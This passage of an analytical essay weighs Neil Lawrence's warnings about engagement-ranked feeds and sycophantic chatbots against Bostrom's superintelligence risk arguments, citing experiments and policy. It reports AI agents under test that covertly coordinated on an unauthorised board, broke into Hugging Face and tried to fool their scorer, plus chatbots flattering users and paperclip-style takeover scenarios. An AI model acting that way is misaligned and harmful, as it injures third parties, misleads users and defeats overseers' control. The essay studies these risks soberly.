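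Switching the ranking on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Among those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and people still see posts from accounts they follow in a chronological feed. But people who had sought out the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

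This result supports Lawrence's idea that a feed can turn people's passing responses into lasting choices about whom they associate with. It fits less well with his idea that software reflects people's own prejudices back to them, because the average shift went in one direction and dislike of the other party did not change. A one-way shift on a platform with a single powerful owner is closer to his 2015 worry about control by a few people. However, the experiment did not test intentions, and an earlier study had found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the site.

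Other researchers changed only how many of the most hostile posts people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find political posts that expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, they moved these posts down the feeds of some X users and added more of them to the feeds of others. A total of 1,256 people completed the experiment. Those who saw far fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. People's anger and sadness also changed as they scrolled, but the researchers found no lasting difference in a survey after the experiment.

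Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. That figure includes the control groups, who were right to report no effect because the researchers had not rearranged their feeds. It therefore does not establish that people fail to notice the influence.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but not that ranking by engagement promotes such posts. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts drew more than other posts. But Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking promoted hostility, possibly because of which responses the software counts and how heavily it weights them.

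### Chatbots that take the user's side

Developers also train chatbots on what people respond to. Once a language model has learned to predict text, people compare its answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement and leads to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

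As with the feed, nobody has to intend this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which take about as much thought as liking a post. The company later said this reward may have weakened the training that limited flattery.

CFG cites a comparison in which leading models affirmed users' feelings and endorsed their judgments about 45% more often than people did in similar situations. The gap was 46% when human judges thought the user had behaved badly. CFG also reports that models agree with users more when they have more information about them. Personal data did little to make chatbots more persuasive in the experiments on political argument, but it may make them more agreeable.

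Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic chatbots affect users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic responses left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated those responses as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show whether sycophancy left more conflicts unresolved.

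Sycophancy is harder to correct than a feed of angry posts, because users do not object to it. Twitter users could say that they didn't want the political tweets the software had picked. But when a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel with their sister, the answer also changes what they think about the quarrel, so they have no complaint. If the developer asks for their considered opinion, they may well ask for more answers like that one.

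### Designing for human weaknesses

Lawrence's remaining remedy from 2017 was to study human biases closely enough to build machines that are "sensitive to our foibles, rather than exploitative of them". For a feed, the simplest approach is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues found a way to do this without giving people more like-minded content. Many tweets tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that were not hostile to opponents. This greatly reduced hostility, but the researchers, not the users, had decided that hostility was bad.

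A platform could also pay more attention to slower decisions. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the far-sighted self decides whether to visit, and the impulsive self prolongs the visit. How often people come back is therefore a better guide to benefit than how long they stay, and computer scientists have designed recommendation software that learns from return visits. But in practice, habit also brings people back. Tracking return visits would not reveal sycophancy either, because Cheng's participants were keener to go back to the chatbot that flattered them.

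In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people who used these platforms on a desktop computer to keep their normal feeds or see one of the alternatives for six months around the 2024 American election. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

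On average, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. A platform that stops ranking purely for engagement may therefore lose very little of its users' time, or even gain some. But people reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, and the extra news did not measurably improve their knowledge of the news.

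Lawrence's phrase "what we aspire to" could mean what users want on reflection or what is good for society. Stray and colleagues found that the added news reduced hostility between the parties but was among the changes that made people's experience worse. When these aims conflict, a designer who wants to aim for something better than engagement has to choose between them.

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves part of that choice to users. The largest platforms must offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed is the usual example. The experiments suggest that people who choose one will spend less time on the platform but may see more untrustworthy content, and will still see posts from accounts the ranking led them to follow. Many people will never choose it. Three quarters of the users in the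 X experiment were on the ranked feed, the default, before the experiment began.

The European Union's AI Act targets manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban would cover System Zero only where the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An evening lost to car-park arguments or a single flattering answer probably doesn't qualify. CFG argues that the harm builds up over many such exchanges, and that rules that apply a fixed threshold to each system cannot deal with it. Proving that kind of harm would require detailed records of individual users over long periods, which only the platforms have.

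## Lawrence's case against Bostrom's superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that people will very likely build one sooner or later, and that a machine able to improve its own design could pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goal could be, so a brilliant machine might have a trivial one. Machines with very different goals would still have reason to do some of the same things, such as staying switched on, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A machine built to make paperclips might therefore, without any malice, use up what people need to live and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom does not predict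 when superintelligence will arrive, but he wants researchers to learn how to control such a machine before anyone can build it.

Lawrence replies that System Zero is nearer, that superintelligence as Bostrom describes it is implausible, and that talk of it is a distraction. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, System Zero could come first and superintelligence could still follow, and people can pay too much attention to a real danger. In a long blog post in May 2016, Lawrence argued mainly that this kind of superintelligence is implausible, and he added to that argument in *The Atomic Human*.

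### Whether intelligence can be ranked

Lawrence's first complaint in 2016 was that Bostrom never defines intelligence, which lets him combine different abilities into a worst case. He contrasts this with machining, where engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools until the tools were far more precise than any human hand. Engineers can define precision by the tolerance of the finished part, so they can say how much it has improved and where physics will limit it.

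Bostrom had defined intelligence in 2012 as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. That definition is too loose to measure a machine with, but his argument may not need a more precise one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers Bostrom describes, defends him in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It uses a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word "intelligence". If people can build a system that programs better than they do, that system can build a still better programmer. If skill at programming brings other reasoning skills, those will grow too. Both conditions are open to doubt, but a definition of intelligence would not settle either.

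The book makes a stronger argument with the card game Top Trumps. A Ferrari beats a van on speed but loses on carrying capacity, so which vehicle is better depends on the job. Lawrence thinks the same is true of minds. He says people can rank decisions once they know the task, but Bostrom wrongly ranks the decision-makers themselves. He dismisses the "technological singularity", the idea of runaway self-improvement, as "hooey".

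Bostrom accepts part of this. In a passage quoted by MIRI, he says that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. But superintelligence does not require a single scale, because a card that won in every category would be the best card however many categories there were. Lawrence has to show that nobody could make such a card. Nobody could make one for vehicles, because a body big enough for a load of bathroom tiles slows a car down. For minds, he suggested in 2016 that human emotional intelligence may come from how little people can communicate, so a machine could not match it without the same handicap. But large language models, which he says can converse like a human, do not have that handicap.

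The danger doesn't require a machine to outperform humans at everything either. The skills that concern Bostrom include strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research. A machine that excelled at these would be no easier to stop if it were bad at comforting a grieving friend.

Reviewers have drawn different lessons from the book's account of human limits. Matthew Syed, in The Sunday Times, read it as concluding that AI will never replicate what it means to be human, whether or not it threatens the species. Lawrence's reason, which he gave to New Scientist, is that people, unlike machines, can die, be betrayed and lose their reputations. Syed is right to treat the threat as a separate question, because a virus can kill millions without having a reputation to lose.

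Norman Lewis, in Spiked, objected to portraying people as fragile and no match for their own technology, when they can choose to shape it. If he is right, both Lawrence and Bostrom are too gloomy. But Lawrence's argument about fast thinking concerns the person scrolling through a social media feed, who has much less power over it than a parliament does. Lawrence also ends his book by urging people to keep machines as their servants, which assumes the agency that Lewis accuses him of underrating. Bostrom can agree that people are able to shape technology now and still worry that they will lose this power if they wait too long to use it.

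### The limits of prediction

Lawrence also argues that uncertainty puts a ceiling on intelligence. Small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and extra computing power does little to delay this. To take a simple case, suppose an initial error *ε* doubles every *d* days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. Then:

$$\text{useful forecast, in days} = d \times \log_2\frac{E}{\varepsilon}$$

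If a forecast's error doubles daily, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by only about ten. Lawrence says a machine that understood this would often suspend judgment and do nothing, whereas Bostrom's machines pursue their plans with great confidence.

Uncertainty limits people's predictions too, so a machine only needs to predict better than they do. The limit may also be very high. Lawrence tends to agree with Bostrom that machine intelligence will level off far above ours, although he doubts that the results will be unimaginable. So the argument from uncertainty rules out an all-knowing machine, but a machine could still be dangerous without knowing everything.

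Speed would also help a machine to cope with uncertainty. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, makes several of the same criticisms as Lawrence and objects that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI replies that the time saved is the problem. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It could wait for each of its opponents' moves and then spend the equivalent of a century on its response, so it would not have to predict them. It would still have to wait for slow physical processes, such as building a particle accelerator, and MIRI accepts that this could give people time to intervene.

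Lawrence draws a lesson from Jules Verne, who in 1865 imagined Americans reaching the moon with an enormous gun. Rules written for moon guns would have been little use for rockets, and he thinks detailed plans for controlling superintelligence would be no more useful. That's a fair point about detailed rules, but Verne was right that Americans would reach the moon, and Bostrom could likewise be right about the danger even if he is wrong about the mechanism.

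### Savant idiots

Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made enough, so it keeps making them until it has consumed everything within reach. Lawrence calls such a machine a "savant idiot", brilliant in general but stupid in one particular way. He thinks the idea contradicts itself, because a superintelligent machine would not waste energy on a job that was almost certainly finished. He also argues that even the simplest person balances many conflicting goals, so a machine with one crude goal would fall short of people in an important respect.

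Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently directly counters this. Energy is wasted only if there is something better to do with it. A person stops counting paperclips because they want their dinner, but a machine with no other goal has nothing to save its energy for. Lawrence's own definition of intelligence, using information to make decisions that save energy "in pursuit of a given task", also allows a machine to be highly intelligent in pursuit of an idiotic task. He added the reference to a task after two readers told him the original wording was sloppy.

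Davis also argues that a machine that manipulates people must understand what they consider moral, and that if it understands morality, making it behave morally should not be hard. He suggests telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. MIRI replies that understanding a motive is different from sharing it, just as a con artist can know what his victims think is right without being moved by it.

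Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and he says in a footnote that it does not imply anything about which goals would be easy to give a machine. Lawrence could still be right that developers of broadly capable machines will end up giving them broad, humane goals. But that would be a finding about how developers train machines, and it does not follow from the meaning of the word "superintelligence".

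This part of the dispute is awkward for Lawrence, because System Zero is a capable optimiser with a crude goal. A feed that can predict what millions of people will click, but not whether they will be glad they clicked, is also a savant idiot. He can reply that System Zero is narrow and that a broader intelligence would have better judgment, but he would then need to explain why wider skills should bring better goals.

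Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares many of Bostrom's concerns, used social media feeds to connect the two worries in *Human Compatible* (2019). Software rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme views may be the easiest to predict. The software can therefore promote extremism without anyone wanting it to, because its designers left something that matters out of the objective, as the owner of the paperclip machine did.

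The feed experiments offer only limited support for Russell's example. Some found that ranking changed people's feelings or opinions, but none showed that software had made people more predictable in order to collect clicks. Russell's and Bostrom's worries both start with a badly chosen goal, but Bostrom's machine can also stop people from correcting it. An engineer can change a feed's objective, and although the company may refuse for the sake of profit, the software won't plan to prevent the change.

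### Personal data

Lawrence's remaining objection in 2016 was that Bostrom had overlooked the source of AI's recent successes, which was more computing power and more data, much of it personal. Lawrence thought the omission mattered in practice because governments could influence the development of AI by changing the rules on data. Bostrom instead spent large parts of his book on copying the human brain in software. Lawrence thought this uneven, since anyone who understood the brain well enough to copy it would already know how to connect it to a computer. Davis, by contrast, thought Bostrom's survey of the possible routes was the best he had seen.

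This is a reasonable complaint about what the book left out, and it helps explain why Bostrom had little to offer anyone worried about feeds. But the importance of data does not make superintelligence less likely. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, a reply to another sceptic, gives the example of a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years. That is about 100,000 consultations, roughly as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the health service's records would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of experience. Large amounts of data could therefore lead to superhuman ability. Tighter rules on personal data would not rule this out, since software can also learn by playing games against itself or by writing programs and checking whether they work.

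### Which danger is nearer

In 2015 Lawrence wrote that an unregulated System Zero was what people could actually create within five years. By 2020 the largest platforms were ranking posts by predicted responses, with little regard for the wider effects. It was an easy forecast, because Facebook already ranked posts this way when he made it. "Unregulated" was slightly too strong, since the European Union's data-protection law had applied since 2018. The forecast was right about the timing, but the mostly modest effects of personalised messages suggest that System Zero has less power over individuals than he feared.

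Lawrence's claim that System Zero is nearer also depends on how far away superintelligence is. In 2016 he placed Bostrom's concerns 30 or more years in the future, too far off to predict. Ten years later, AI agents gave people a reason to reconsider that timeline.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two independent research groups, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly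 to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

The agents were trying to get a better test score. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had found a way to cheat within hours, but acted on the mistaken assumption that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They then spent days looking for ways to fool it. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, their most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer operated. Some ended their own attempts at the test to collect information for the others.

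The agents are an excellent example of a savant idiot, because they could coordinate a project lasting several days yet attacked another company to solve a problem that did not exist. This counts heavily against Lawrence's view that a capable system would be too sensible to pursue a crude goal by extreme means. It also fits Bostrom's prediction that machines will seek information and resources because these are useful for almost any goal. Even the agents that gave up their own attempts fit Bostrom's account, since he wrote in 2012 that software agents might care little about their individual survival and behave more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons.

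But the agents were nowhere near superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. They misunderstood their own test, and Greenblatt reports that the investigators did not see them succeed in altering the original records of their actions. The investigators also found that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nothing in these findings suggests that the agents had ambitions beyond the test or would have resisted being switched off. The investigation covered only one week and about 1,300 transcripts, and its terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. One of the investigators nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

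The break-in does not fit what Lawrence expected of the near future either. The agents did not exploit anyone's fast thinking or need data on anyone's habits. Lawrence was right that System Zero would come before superintelligence, but he was wrong to treat it as the only machine danger worth attention in the meantime, because systems can escape their operators' control well before they outperform people at everything.

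### Whether talk of superintelligence distracts

Lawrence called talk of sentient AI "a total distraction" in 2015, and in the book he says the same of superintelligence. He partly means that engineers learn nothing from the idea about the systems they build, a claim that is harder to defend since the July break-in. He also means that people who worry about Armageddon will neglect problems that already exist. One of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this concern, remarking that Bostrom's vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that it isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

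Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public opinion. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks. Reading about the threat to humanity made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they were still more concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

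One result did suggest that the catastrophe stories distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, they lowered people's ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the change was negligible and in the opposite direction. In the first, the same kind of stories made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. Overall, the evidence is against the idea that alarming headlines make the public forget about everyday problems.

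However, the participants could rate every risk as serious, while a minister with one bill to draft or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Lawrence's claim is more plausible for these limited resources, but it needs evidence that the money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that a rise in both investment and existential worry proves little, since the success of ChatGPT could have caused both.

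Fear of catastrophe may also hold attention less well than Lawrence assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that nearby harms, such as threats to jobs and mental health, raised more concern than extinction did. Talk of superintelligence might even draw attention to other problems. Lawrence's own 2015 post began with popular fears about the fate of humanity and used them to introduce System Zero.

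### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the assumption that present harms and existential ones are separate subjects. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

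Her illustration is set in 2040. AI assistants and recommendation software have manipulated people for years, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has destroyed many jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer believe the same sources cannot agree on what is happening or cooperate to fix it. Regional conflicts grow into wars. System Zero contributes to this collapse by helping to remove the trust that recovery would require.

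Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. The feed experiments don't settle whether her scenario is right, because they lasted weeks or months and the scenario depends on decades of damage.

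*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that present-day AI could worsen other existential risks. This is easier to believe, because a population that disagrees about basic facts will probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly, even if its feeds could never destroy it on their own.

Either version gives someone who fears for humanity's survival a reason to care about System Zero, but the two dangers call for different safeguards. Kasirzadeh proposes central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear controls, and a network of bodies that watch for gradual damage in particular sectors and share what they find. The network would be much harder to run, because its members would have to recognise that harms were accumulating dangerously while each one still looked tolerable.
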